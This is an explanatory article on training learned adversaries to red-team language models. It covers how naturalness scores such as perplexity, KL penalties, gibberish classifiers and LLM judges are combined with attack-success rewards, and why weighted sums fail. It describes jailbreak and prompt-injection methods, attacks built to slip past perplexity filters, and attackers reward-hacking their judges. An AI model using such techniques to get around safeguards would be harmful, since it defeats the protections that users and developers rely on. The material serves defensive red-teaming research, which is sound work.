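# Trading off attack strength against naturalness in learned adversaries

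## What a learned adversary is and why naturalness matters

A learned adversary is a machine-learning model that researchers train to find inputs on which another model fails. Most recent work concerns language models, where the inputs are text, such as a question to a chatbot or a paragraph on a web page that an AI agent will read during a task. Developers use learned adversaries mainly for red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its faults before someone else does. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration, in which one language model wrote questions that drew offensive replies from a chatbot. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort, an OpenAI adversary whose training took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of the company's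 recent production models.

An adversary rewarded only for successful attacks may learn to produce text that a simple filter would catch or that no user would write. Designers therefore often add a second reward for naturalness, which measures how closely an attack resembles the ordinary inputs the target receives. Attacks that score higher on one reward tend to score lower on the other.

### Attacker, target and judge

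In the basic set-up, an attacker model writes an input, a target model replies to it, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a failure. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, describe a target $M$ that turns a prompt $p$ into a response $M(p)$, and a judge that sees both the prompt and the response when scoring the response. The judge can be a person, but training needs far more judgments than people can give, so in practice it is usually a program. Perez and colleagues used a classifier for offensive language, and note that a few lines of code would be enough to detect a leaked social security number.

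What counts as failure depends on the kind of attack. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the target gives help its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the target reads, such as an email or a search result, to divert it from what its user asked for.

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, start from that definition and argue that many published comparisons fail because studies count different things. Wallace and colleagues, for example, report the percentage of test instances in which at least one attack works. If each attack has an independent 10% chance of success, the rate per attack is 10%, but the rate per instance with ten tries is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

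### One training step

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, set out the training loop in a form that fits most systems of this kind:

1. The attacker produces a candidate attack by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) after another from its own probabilities.
2. The target receives the attack and samples a reply.
3. The judge scores the result. In their case the score is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the reply is toxic.
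4. A training algorithm adjusts the attacker's internal weights so that high-scoring attacks become more likely next time.

This is reinforcement learning, which means learning from scored attempts without being given the right answer. The score is called the reward, and the rule the learner uses to pick its next action is called its policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that for a language model, the policy is the model itself.

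*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) gives a reward of 1 to a successful attack, 0 to a failed one, and −0.2 to output that contains no readable attack. Suppose the attacker makes eight attempts, of which two succeed, five fail and one is unreadable. The average reward is 0.225. Many algorithms subtract that average from each reward, which gives +0.775 for each success, −0.225 for each failure and −0.425 for the unreadable attempt. They then raise the probability of the successes and lower that of the rest, in proportion to these values. Over thousands of such steps, the attacker learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, including outputs it rewards by mistake. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker can score well by finding weaknesses in the judge instead of the target. This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring high on the reward as written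 while missing its purpose.

GPT-Red follows the same outline, with some additions. The attacker can try drafts on the target before it submits a final attack, and an attack that breaks the rules of the scenario gets no reward. Training also updates the target, rewarding it for resisting attacks, so the attacker has to keep finding new ones.

### Perplexity and KL divergence

None of this accounts for naturalness, which must be expressed as a number to be included in the reward. The usual starting point is a reference model, a fixed language model that serves as the standard for ordinary text.

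Perplexity measures how badly the reference model predicts a given text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 2.079 and 1.386, which average 1.386. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, 4, so the model was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens. Replacing the last token with one of probability 1/1024 raises the perplexity to 16. The same replacement in a long text would barely change the perplexity, because the average would include many more tokens.

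A text's perplexity depends on the model used to compute it. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* shows this with a toy language of three colour words. A five-word text that is mostly "red" has perplexity 3 under a model that gives all three colours equal probability, and 1.89 under a model that has learned to give "red" a higher probability. The chapter also includes tweets in African American English and Nigerian Pidgin, with words and spellings that rarely occur in other varieties of English. These tweets would have high perplexity under a model trained on newspapers, even though they are ordinary messages.

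Where perplexity grades one text, KL divergence compares two whole distributions, here the attacker's distribution over attacks and the reference model's distribution over text:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the attacker and the reference model give every text the same probability, and it grows as the attacker favours texts to which the reference model gives low probability. Its value depends on the order in which the two are compared. Suppose there are only two possible texts, and the attacker writes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 while the reference model gives each 0.5. The divergence of attacker from reference is then 0.37, and that of reference from attacker is 0.51.

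An attacker can look natural by perplexity but not by KL divergence. For example, an attacker might always write the same fluent sentence of twenty tokens, with perplexity 4. Each attack looks unremarkable by itself, but the reference model would almost never produce that exact sentence, so the KL divergence is $20 \times \ln 4$, about 28.

Yun and colleagues put KL divergence straight into the attacker's objective. The attacker maximizes

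$$\mathbb{E}[\text{judge's score}] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{attacker} \,\|\, \text{reference})$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of straying from the reference model. They say the penalty keeps prompts natural and comprehensible. Perez and colleagues had used a similar penalty for another purpose, to stop the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-scoring question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), writing about reinforcement learning for language models in general, gives both explanations: the penalty holds the model where its language is known to be reasonable, and without it training can end in a narrow set of responses that exploit errors in the reward.

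### Two reasons to want natural attacks

An unnatural attack is easy to filter out. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that about 90% of the strings produced by the best-known token search have a perplexity above 1,000. A developer who tests only with such strings learns little about how well a system protected by a perplexity filter would hold up. This reason for making attacks natural applies only if there is a filter. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that people do not normally inspect what goes into a language model, so an attacker gains little by making an attack look innocent to people. The idea of the imperceptible attack comes from image recognition, where researchers had assumed a human onlooker.

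The other reason naturalness matters is that natural attacks give better evidence of risk in use, which would be true even if filters did not exist. Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed test cases because these represent failures that users may actually meet, unlike the nonsense strings that gradient-based search can produce. Beutel and colleagues likewise object to machine-optimized suffixes because they are unlikely to come from real users, "even adversarial ones". They also penalized long attacks, partly because they believed real people are more likely to stumble on short and simple ones. A target that fails only on inputs nobody sends has a real weakness, but its failure rate on those inputs is almost no guide to risk in use.

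*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives both reasons in a single sentence, as arguments for attacks with low perplexity, and adds that such attacks make better negative examples for training. The two purposes call for different measures, though it is tempting to use one number for both.

To get past a filter, an attack only needs a score on the permitted side of the filter's threshold, and making it more fluent after that doesn't help. If the goal is a representative test, there is no threshold, and the relevant measure is how likely the target's users are to send such an input. That likelihood depends on topic, purpose and length as well as grammar.

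Perplexity can err in either direction as a stand-in for that probability. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that code, web addresses and mathematics may naturally have high perplexity and set off false alarms, although users send them all the time. Experiments by Perez and colleagues illustrate the opposite error. Their most aggressively trained attacker drew offensive replies from the target more than 40% of the time, against 3.7% for questions sampled without training. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what someone would do if invisible worked well. Such questions are fluent, so a perplexity filter would probably let them through, even though they are a very poor sample of what people ask a chatbot.

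Hardy and colleagues distinguish fluent attacks from likely ones. They train the attacker to continue ordinary Reddit conversations, and they score each attack by the probability that the target would have generated it. This score fits the second purpose better than a general fluency score does, but it still measures what a model would write, which may differ from what people write.

What counts as natural also depends on where the attack enters. Wallace and colleagues discard jailbreak attempts that do not resemble plausible user conversations. For prompt injections, they sometimes require the attack to fit the expected format of a tool's output or stay under a length limit. Agents routinely read blocks of structured data in tool outputs, though it would be odd for a person to type one.

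### Searching over tokens and training a writer

Jailbreak attacks can be divided into methods that search for an attack string and methods that train a model to write attacks. For studying the trade-off between success and naturalness, this division is more useful than the one surveys often use, which sorts attacks by the level at which they work. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, separates token-level from prompt-level attacks and finds that prompt-level attacks are typically more natural and easier to interpret.

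The standard search comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It appends tokens to a harmful request and improves them by repeated substitution, using the target model's gradients (which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the output) to shortlist promising swaps. The search produces a string and doesn't train an attacker model, so a new problem generally requires a new search, although Zou and colleagues also looked for universal suffixes that work across many requests. Jain and colleagues put the number of model evaluations for such an attack at 513,000. The search doesn't favour real words, and the results mostly look like gibberish.

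A trained attacker starts as a pretrained language model. Perez and colleagues chose a large one so that its questions would be well-formed, and GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5. Most of the compute goes into training, after which the model can write new attacks for new situations by ordinary sampling. Its attacks are also of a different kind, which *Breaking the Assumptions* calls "semantic" jailbreaks. These read as fluent language, and removing a short string of tokens would not disarm them, because the harm comes from what the prompt means.

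A naturalness term therefore has a different job in each case. In a token search, it has to move the string from noise towards language. Jain and colleagues tried this by adding a perplexity term to the search, and found that the optimizer could not achieve low perplexity and a successful jailbreak together. They attribute the failure to the difficulty of optimizing over discrete text with the tools of the time. People had already been writing fluent, effective attacks by hand for some time, so the result does not show that fluent attacks are weak. A trained attacker is fluent from the first step, and the term has to preserve that fluency while the reward for success pushes the attacker away from it. Hardy and colleagues report that optimizing an attacker for toxicity alone raises the perplexity of its attacks.

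### Success plotted against naturalness

We can plot each trained attacker as a point, with naturalness on the horizontal axis and attack success rate on the vertical axis. For now, let low perplexity stand for naturalness. Suppose attacker A succeeds with 60% of its attacks at a typical perplexity of 400, attacker B with 40% at 30, and attacker C with 35% at 90. In the terminology of *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026), B Pareto-dominates C because it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one (here, it is better on both). Neither A nor B dominates the other. The points that no other point dominates make up the Pareto front, and along it, any gain in naturalness lowers the success rate.

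With many attackers, the front becomes a curve that falls towards the right. Hardy and colleagues traced such a curve by retraining their attacker with different weights on perplexity.

A perplexity filter is a vertical line on this graph. A filter set at 100 blocks everything to the left of that line. This stops most of A's attacks, except for a few that are more fluent than its average, and leaves B as the strongest remaining attacker. Moving the line to the right blocks more attacks, but it also starts to block harmless inputs, which are spread along the same axis.

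The line has no counterpart when the aim is a representative test. The horizontal axis then has to measure similarity to what users send instead of perplexity, and the points may change order. The attacker that keeps generating questions about invisibility would be well to the right on the perplexity graph and much further left on the similarity graph.

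## How naturalness is scored and put into the reward

Designers score both naturalness and attack success automatically. The main naturalness scores are the text's likelihood under a reference model, a KL penalty for diverging from the attacker's starting model, a gibberish classifier's output, and a language model's rating of coherence. Most designs multiply the score by a weight and add it to the reward for success.

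### Likelihood under a reference model

For an attack $a$ that follows a context $s$, such as the conversation so far, this score is the average log-probability per token:

$$\frac{1}{\text{len}(a)} \ln p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$$

One naturalness score is the average log-probability per token that a reference model assigns to the adversary's text, which equals minus the logarithm of perplexity. Computing it takes one pass through the reference model and no text generation, but the designer needs access to that model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

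The designer also has to choose the reference model. According to *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), attack methods typically use the target model, while defence methods more often use one strong model for all inputs. An attack can therefore score as fluent under the model used in its training but less fluent under the one used by the filter.

*How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) scores naturalness with a 5-gram model of English novels, which predicts each word from the four before it, instead of a large language model. According to the paper, large language models learn from a mixture of languages, slang and program code, which distorts their perplexity scores for English. It also uses a questionnaire in which people compare pairs of prompts for fluency. However, a model of novels would give a very low probability to "Wifi drops on 5ghz but not 2.4, any fix?",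 which is a typical message to a chatbot.

### A KL penalty towards the starting model

The KL penalty charges the attacker for moving away from the model it was before training. For each attack $x$, the reward loses

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(x)}$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the attacker now gives to $x$, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(x)$ is the probability that it gave before training. On average over the attacker's outputs, this comes to $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which has two parts:

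$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) = \mathbb{E}[\ln \pi_{\text{start}}(x)] - \mathbb{E}[\ln \pi(x)]$$

The penalty has two parts. The first is a likelihood score with the starting model as reference. The second is the attacker's entropy, which is high when the attacker spreads its output over many texts. The entropy part discourages the attacker from always writing the same fluent text, which a likelihood score alone would not do.

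The penalty requires only a frozen copy of the starting model and one more pass through it, with no data about users. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoid keeping a separate copy by storing everything the attacker learns in a small add-on to its weights, which they switch off to recover the starting model.

Because the penalty depends on how often the attacker generates a text, it can be large even when the text is ordinary. Suppose the starting model generates a question about today's weather once in a million outputs, and the trained attacker generates it half the time. The log-ratio is then $\ln 500{,}000$, or about 13, although the question sounds natural.

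### A classifier for gibberish

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) adds the term $G(x) = -P(x \text{ is gibberish})$ to the reward, taking the probability from a public classifier. This takes one pass through the classifier and doesn't require any language model's probabilities. But somebody must have labelled examples of gibberish, and the labels depend on that person's view of what people write. The classifier's documentation distinguishes random letters, "word salad" and "mild gibberish", which means text with grammatical errors. Its example of word salad, "22 madhur old punjab pickle chennai", could easily be a shopping search, and its example of mild gibberish is a sentence that a language learner might write.

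The penalty was easy to satisfy in training. All the methods that Hong and colleagues compared soon wrote mostly readable text, and after that the penalty had little further effect. It removes unreadable text but doesn't distinguish a common question from a bizarre one.

### A language-model judge

A designer can also write down what counts as natural and have a large language model apply the description. Bullwinkel and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to grade each attack from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the attacker's goal ($f$), compliance with the assigned strategy ($c$), and coherence and fluency ($h$). The grades combine into one score, partly by multiplication:

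$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{f\,(c+h)}{200}$$

Coherence contributes modestly to the reward. An attack with the maximum score for $f$ and $c$ and zero for $h$ still scores 0.5 overall, and this overall score has half the weight of the reward for success.

A judge needs only the text and a rubric, so a designer can change the criteria by rewriting a few sentences. However, every attack requires a call to a large model, in addition to the call that grades the target's reply. Short conversational messages are a likely source of error, because a message like "No, the other one, like before but blue" is normal in the middle of a chat but barely coherent by itself. The same system also sets the score to zero when an attack contains a code block, a heading or a numbered list. These usually mean that the attacker has started answering the harmful request instead of making it, but a user's message with three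 numbered questions would also fail the check.

### A KL penalty alone

The 2022 system of Perez and colleagues relied on the KL penalty. Its training loss gave weight $\alpha$ to the penalty and $1-\alpha$ to the reward for offensive replies. The only other check on form was a fixed reward of −3 for an attempt without a question mark. The attacker started from a language model already trained on questions that drew offensive replies, so the penalty kept it close to a distribution that was itself somewhat adversarial.

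The table gives their results for three values of $\alpha$ and three comparisons. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences a question shares with other questions, so a high value means little variety.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Questions that are themselves offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling without training | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
| Starting model for reinforcement learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
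| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.35$ | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces the weight of the penalty relative to the reward by about a third. This triples the share of offensive replies and removes most of the variety. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the attacker roughly matches the human adversaries in both success and variety while asking far fewer openly offensive questions. A filter for offensive questions would therefore catch more of the human attacks than of the learned ones.

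These figures show a trade-off between success and variety. Perez and colleagues call the questions from all their methods fluent, so a fluency score might have changed little even as the questions became nearly identical. Changes in fluency and variety both affect the KL penalty, so its value alone can't be used to tell which has occurred.

*No Offense Taken* (2023), a small follow-up, used a version of GPT-2 as the attacker, again with a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning raised the share of offensive replies from 42% to 69% when the starting model was already a strong attacker, but only from 3.7% to 4.2% when it was a weak one. One would expect this difference from a penalty that ties the attacker to its starting model, though a single small experiment cannot rule out other causes.

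Later designs have kept the penalty and added to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues train attackers that hold conversations of several turns, using the penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ alongside their judge. Their attackers still lose variety, and almost always end up presenting the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Yun and colleagues change the aim of training. They argue that an attacker trained only to maximize reward exploits a few high-scoring kinds of prompt, so the reward should guide it to sample harmful prompts of many different kinds.

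### Curiosity-driven red teaming

Hong and colleagues tried to get variety from the KL penalty and failed. A higher weight gave more varied attacks but fewer toxic replies, and no weight they tried gave both. They explain that a heavy penalty makes the attacker imitate its starting model, which may be a poor attacker, and that nothing in the reward encourages it to try something new. Their method, named after "curiosity" rewards in reinforcement learning that pay for exploring, has a separate term for each aim:

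$$R(y) + G(x) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(x)} - \lambda_E \ln \pi(x) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{words}}(x) + \lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x)$$

$R(y)$ is the toxicity of the target's reply and $G(x)$ is the gibberish penalty. The term with $\lambda_E$ rewards entropy. The two $B$ terms reward novelty. One falls when an attack shares word sequences with earlier attacks, and the other falls when it resembles them in meaning, as measured by the similarity of sentence embeddings.

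The design needs a gibberish penalty because of how its other terms are weighted. The attacker that maximizes this objective would give each text a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{start}}(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda_E)}$, times a factor that depends on the other rewards. Hong and colleagues set $\beta = 0.001$ and $\lambda_E = 0.01$, so the exponent is 1/11. If the starting model writes a sensible sentence a million times as often as a jumbled one, and both earn the same other rewards, the attacker would write the sensible one only about 3.5 times as often. With the KL penalty alone, the ratio would stay at a million. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a similar problem in practice. With a maximum weight of 0.1 on an entropy bonus, their attacker's text remained usable, but at 0.15 the bonus dominated and the text became incoherent.

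Hong and colleagues used the gibberish penalty only in the task where the attacker had to write instructions as a user would. They left it out of their other task, where the attacker added a few words to the opening of a film review. In both tasks, the attacks were more varied than those of earlier reinforcement-learning methods and drew at least as many toxic replies.

They also attacked LLaMA2-7b-chat, whose developers had trained it to avoid toxic replies and reported a 0% toxicity rate on a standard set of prompts. An attacker based on the smallest GPT-2 model found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies, while sixteen people made 100 attempts in total and found none. The small number of human attempts weakens this comparison. If this run produced 40,000 test cases, as their other runs with instructions did, the attacker succeeded about once in 200 attempts, and 100 attempts at that rate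 would find nothing about 60% of the time. The toxicity classifier may also be unreliable, since it gave a toxicity probability of 94% to a published reply that politely tells the user a language model can't become a doctor.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DiveR-CT*, found a flaw in the reward for new meanings. The reward compares each attack with the average of all earlier ones, and after 10,000 attacks one more hardly changes that average. An attacker that finds an unusual attack can therefore repeat it for nearly the same reward each time. *DiveR-CT* instead compares each attack with only its nearest neighbours among the earlier ones, so a repeat immediately stops counting as new. It also replaces the gibberish penalty with a limit on gibberish that the attacker must meet on average.

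*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reuses both novelty measures but compares new attacks only with earlier successful ones. Its attacker rewrites a given harmful request and gets a bonus if a language-model judge finds that the rewrite keeps the original meaning. During training, its largest attacker's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 22% to 68%. The bonus keeps the attacker on topic, but it doesn't measure whether a person would phrase the request that way.

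### Adaptive stress testing and ASTPrompter

Another approach, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most probable ways a system can fail. It was first used in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes tests of prototypes of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots when aircraft come too close. The learned adversary controlled a simulator and searched for the most likely near mid-air collisions. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. Failures in such systems are so rare that simply running the simulator many times would find few of them.

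The adversary receives a reward for reaching a failure and, at each step, the log-probability of what happened at that step. These log-probabilities sum to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the adversary prefers likely failures to unlikely ones. For example, it prefers a collision that requires three sensor errors with probability 1/10 each, which has probability 1/1,000, to a collision that requires a single error with probability 1/10,000.

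Hardy and colleagues brought this aim to language models with ASTPrompter. Their attacker continues a harmless Reddit conversation, the target continues from there, and the exchange runs for three turns. The reward for an attack $a$ after context $s$, with reply $s'$, is

$$\alpha R_\phi(s') + \zeta R_\phi(a, s') + \gamma\, \frac{\ln p_{\text{target}}(a \mid s)}{\text{len}(a)}$$

$R_\phi$ is the probability of unsafe content according to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. The first term scores the reply alone. The term with $\zeta$ scores the attack and the reply together, to catch cases where each is harmless but the combination isn't. The last term is the likelihood score, computed with the target as the reference model.

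ASTPrompter trains its attacker on pairs of continuations. At each turn the attacker writes two continuations, the target replies to both, and the continuation with the higher reward is preferred. Both branches then continue, which gives seven pairs over three turns. Identity preference optimization makes the preferred continuation in each pair more likely and limits how far the attacker can move from its starting model. This limit restrains the attacker's language in addition to the explicit naturalness term in the reward.

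The next table shows results against Llama 3.1 8B from a single training run with $\gamma = 0.25$. AdvPrompter is another trained attacker, which learns from its own successful outputs.

| Attacker | Replies rated unsafe | Mean log perplexity of attacks | Equivalent perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 3.67 | 39 |
| Llama fine-tuned on prompts known to draw toxic text | 7.4% | 3.53 | 34 |
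| AdvPrompter | 5.7% | 4.42 | 83 |
| Prompts by human adversaries | 3.0% | 4.28 | 72 |
| Untrained Llama | 2.6% | 3.07 | 21 |

Hardy and colleagues summarize this as about five times the success of earlier methods with attacks 2.1 times as likely, but the two figures come from comparisons with different methods. The fivefold gain is over the fine-tuned model, whose attacks had slightly lower perplexity than ASTPrompter's. The factor of 2.1 matches the comparison with AdvPrompter. The table still supports the claim that ASTPrompter multiplied the success rate while staying close to the fluency of an untrained model.

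The human prompts have more than three times the perplexity of text from the untrained Llama model, so they count as less natural by this measure. Part of the gap may come from the setting, since the human prompts came from chatbot dialogues rather than Reddit threads. But a language model also tends to find its own samples more predictable than human writing. In aviation, the probabilities come from models of the sensors, aircraft and pilots that the system will meet in service. ASTPrompter has no such model of users. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) uses a model of real user prompts as a substitute and measures fidelity against it.

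When Llama Guard rated each attack and reply together, it judged 57.1% of the pairs unsafe. In at least 18% of cases, then, it judged the pair unsafe but not the reply alone. The attacker can earn the $\zeta$ term by writing unsafe text itself, and the strategies that Hardy and colleagues describe include profanity, sexual content and divisive political topics. The target model continues any text it receives and was not trained as an assistant, so these rates are weak evidence about chatbots that refuse requests.

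Hardy and colleagues also report that low-perplexity attacks succeeded more often than others for every attacker they tested. This is compatible with their finding that training for toxicity alone raises perplexity, because the first result compares attacks by the same attacker and the second compares different attackers. However, their evidence for the first result is a histogram, and in its caption they say the pattern arises because low-perplexity attacks are more likely to be sampled. That would explain a larger number of successes but not a higher success rate.

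The attacks were somewhat useful for defence. After Hardy and colleagues retrained GPT-2 with them as negative examples, the mean unsafety score of its replies to another attacker fell from 0.160 to 0.076.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find failures that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same kinds repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the reward and obtained a wider range of failures. Language-model attackers trained with a KL penalty showed similar repetition, so a preference for likely failures does not by itself produce a varied set.

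### Scoring a token, a prompt or a conversation

A designer can apply these scores to single tokens, whole prompts or whole conversations, and the attacker learns different habits in each case. Suppose an attack has ten tokens, and the reference model gives each a probability of 1/32. The log-probabilities add up to −34.7, and the perplexity is 32. Now put thirty tokens of predictable small talk in front, each with probability 1/2, and assume that the original ten keep their probabilities. The sum falls to −55.5 and the perplexity falls to 4. A whole-prompt score based on the sum therefore penalizes the small talk and trains the attacker to be brief, while a per-token average rewards it and trains the attacker to pad.

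Adaptive stress testing uses the sum of the log-probabilities, while Hardy and colleagues divide that sum by length. If attacks vary in length, their reward favours the most fluent failure, which may not be the most likely one. Their factor of 2.1 also applies to each token, so if two attacks are each twenty tokens long, one whole text is about three million times as likely as the other.

Whether naturalness is scored per token or per prompt also determines which of the attacker's choices training corrects. A KL penalty applied at each token lowers the probability of the specific word that was out of place. A judge's grade for the whole prompt raises or lowers the probability of every word in the prompt, including those that were fine.

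In a conversation, naturalness can be scored for each message or over the whole conversation. Suppose the thirty tokens of small talk are now a separate earlier message. Scored separately, the two messages have perplexities of 2 and 32, but the perplexity over the whole conversation is still 4, so a strange message can pass if enough ordinary ones surround it. Each message can also be scored in context or in isolation. If the earlier message introduces the topic, it might raise the probability of each token in the attack from 1/32 to 1/8. The attack then has a perplexity of 8 in context and still 32 in isolation, so scoring in context rewards an attacker for leading up to its request.

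Bullwinkel and colleagues reward this behaviour explicitly. Their judge reads all the attacker's messages as a series and grades how they progress and how well they pace the escalation. But the reward for success applies to each turn, so that the attacker can learn which message worked. Their larger attacker succeeded on 79.5% of the harmful goals in a standard test with one message and 91.0% with up to five. Better pacing can't explain the whole gain, because an attacker with five messages also has more chances to succeed.

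## Why a weighted sum of the two rewards goes wrong

Most of the rewards described so far are weighted sums. This is a form of scalarization, which means turning several objectives into one number. If $S$ is an attacker's average success and $N$ its average naturalness, both on a scale from 0 to 1, training maximizes

$$J_w = w\,S + (1-w)\,N$$

for some weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Dividing any two positive weights by their sum puts them in this form without changing which attacker scores best.

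Some problems with this formula would remain even if training always found the best attacker. Others come from how training algorithms handle the sum.

### The convex hull

Suppose a designer could end up with a strong, a balanced or a mild attacker. None of the three beats another on both objectives, so all three are on the Pareto front. The table gives their scores and their weighted sums at three weights.

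| Attacker | Success | Naturalness | $J_w$ at $w=0.3$ | $J_w$ at $w=0.5$ | $J_w$ at $w=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mild | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The balanced attacker scores 0.45 at every weight, while the better of the other two always scores at least 0.50, so no weight gives the balanced attacker the highest reward in training.

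On a graph of success against naturalness, the balanced attacker lies below the straight line that joins the other two, and this is enough to rule it out. Every point on the line between attackers $a$ and $c$ is an average of the two, $\lambda a + (1-\lambda)c$, for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Suppose one of these averages is better than attacker $b$ on both objectives. The weighted sum of an average equals the average of the weighted sums, so

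$$J_w(b) < \lambda J_w(a) + (1-\lambda) J_w(c) \le \max\{J_w(a), J_w(c)\}$$

At every weight, either $a$ or $c$ scores higher than $b$.

The attackers that score best for at least one choice of weight form the convex hull, as defined in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014). On a graph of the two rewards, these attackers lie on the upper-right part of a string stretched around all the points. A weighted sum can't reach points on the Pareto front where the front dips inside the string.

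This limitation has long been known in optimization. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) argues geometrically that, when minimizing, weighted sums reach all parts of the front only if the front is convex. For scores to be maximized, the equivalent condition is that the front bulges outwards, up and to the right. *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) makes the same case for reinforcement learning, using three test problems with known fronts. It argues that a learning system should produce a set of solutions that approximates the whole front.

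Preferring a point in a dent can be reasonable. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may choose the mixed site to keep two groups of clients partly satisfied. If no pair of prices would make that site the most valuable, a weighted sum can't express the owner's preference.

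The front could have a dent where two very different attack styles work but a compromise between them doesn't. For example, half-garbled text might lose the effect of a token string without reading like a normal message. Such a front might also help explain why Jain and colleagues' perplexity term failed in a token search.

### Average scores and joint success

Suppose the target sits behind a filter that blocks every input with naturalness below 0.4 and, for simplicity, that every attack has the average naturalness of the attacker that produced it. The filter blocks everything from the strong attacker. The mild and balanced attackers both get through, and the mild one succeeds 10% of the time while the balanced one succeeds 45% of the time. A developer who trained attackers with a weighted sum would find only the strong and mild ones, and would conclude that attacks succeed against the filtered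 system at most 10% of the time.

A mixture of the strong and mild attackers is worse than the balanced attacker, even though its average scores are higher. If we toss a coin before each attack to choose between the two, average success and average naturalness are both 0.50, while the balanced attacker scores 0.45 on each. But the filter blocks the half of the attacks that come from the strong attacker, and the mild attacker's half succeed only 10% of the time. Just 5% of the mixture's attacks therefore pass the filter and succeed, a ninth of the balanced attacker's rate.

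The filter example depends on how many attacks are both natural and successful, and the average success rate and average naturalness don't determine that number. If a share $p$ of attacks succeed and a share $q$ look natural, the share that do both can be anywhere from $\max(0,\, p+q-1)$ to $\min(p, q)$. With $p$ and $q$ both at 50%, this ranges from none of the attacks to half of them.

A weighted sum can give the same average reward to an attacker whose attacks are sometimes both successful and natural and to one whose attacks never are. Suppose each attack scores 0 or 1 for success and 0 or 1 for naturalness. One attacker alternates between successful gibberish and harmless small talk, while another alternates between natural attacks that succeed and gibberish that fails. Both earn an average reward of 0.5 for any weights that sum to 1, although the first never produces an attack that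 could pass a filter and succeed.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a choice between two criteria. One applies the user's preferences to the average outcome, and the other applies them to each outcome and then averages the results. For a commuter with a flexible employer, the average matters, because being early on some days makes up for being late on others. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. The two criteria agree when preferences are linear, as they are in a weighted sum, so a weighted sum cannot represent the strict employer or the filter. Applying the filter's rule to the coin-toss mixture's average scores would give a success rate of 50%, while applying it to each attack gives the true rate of 5%.

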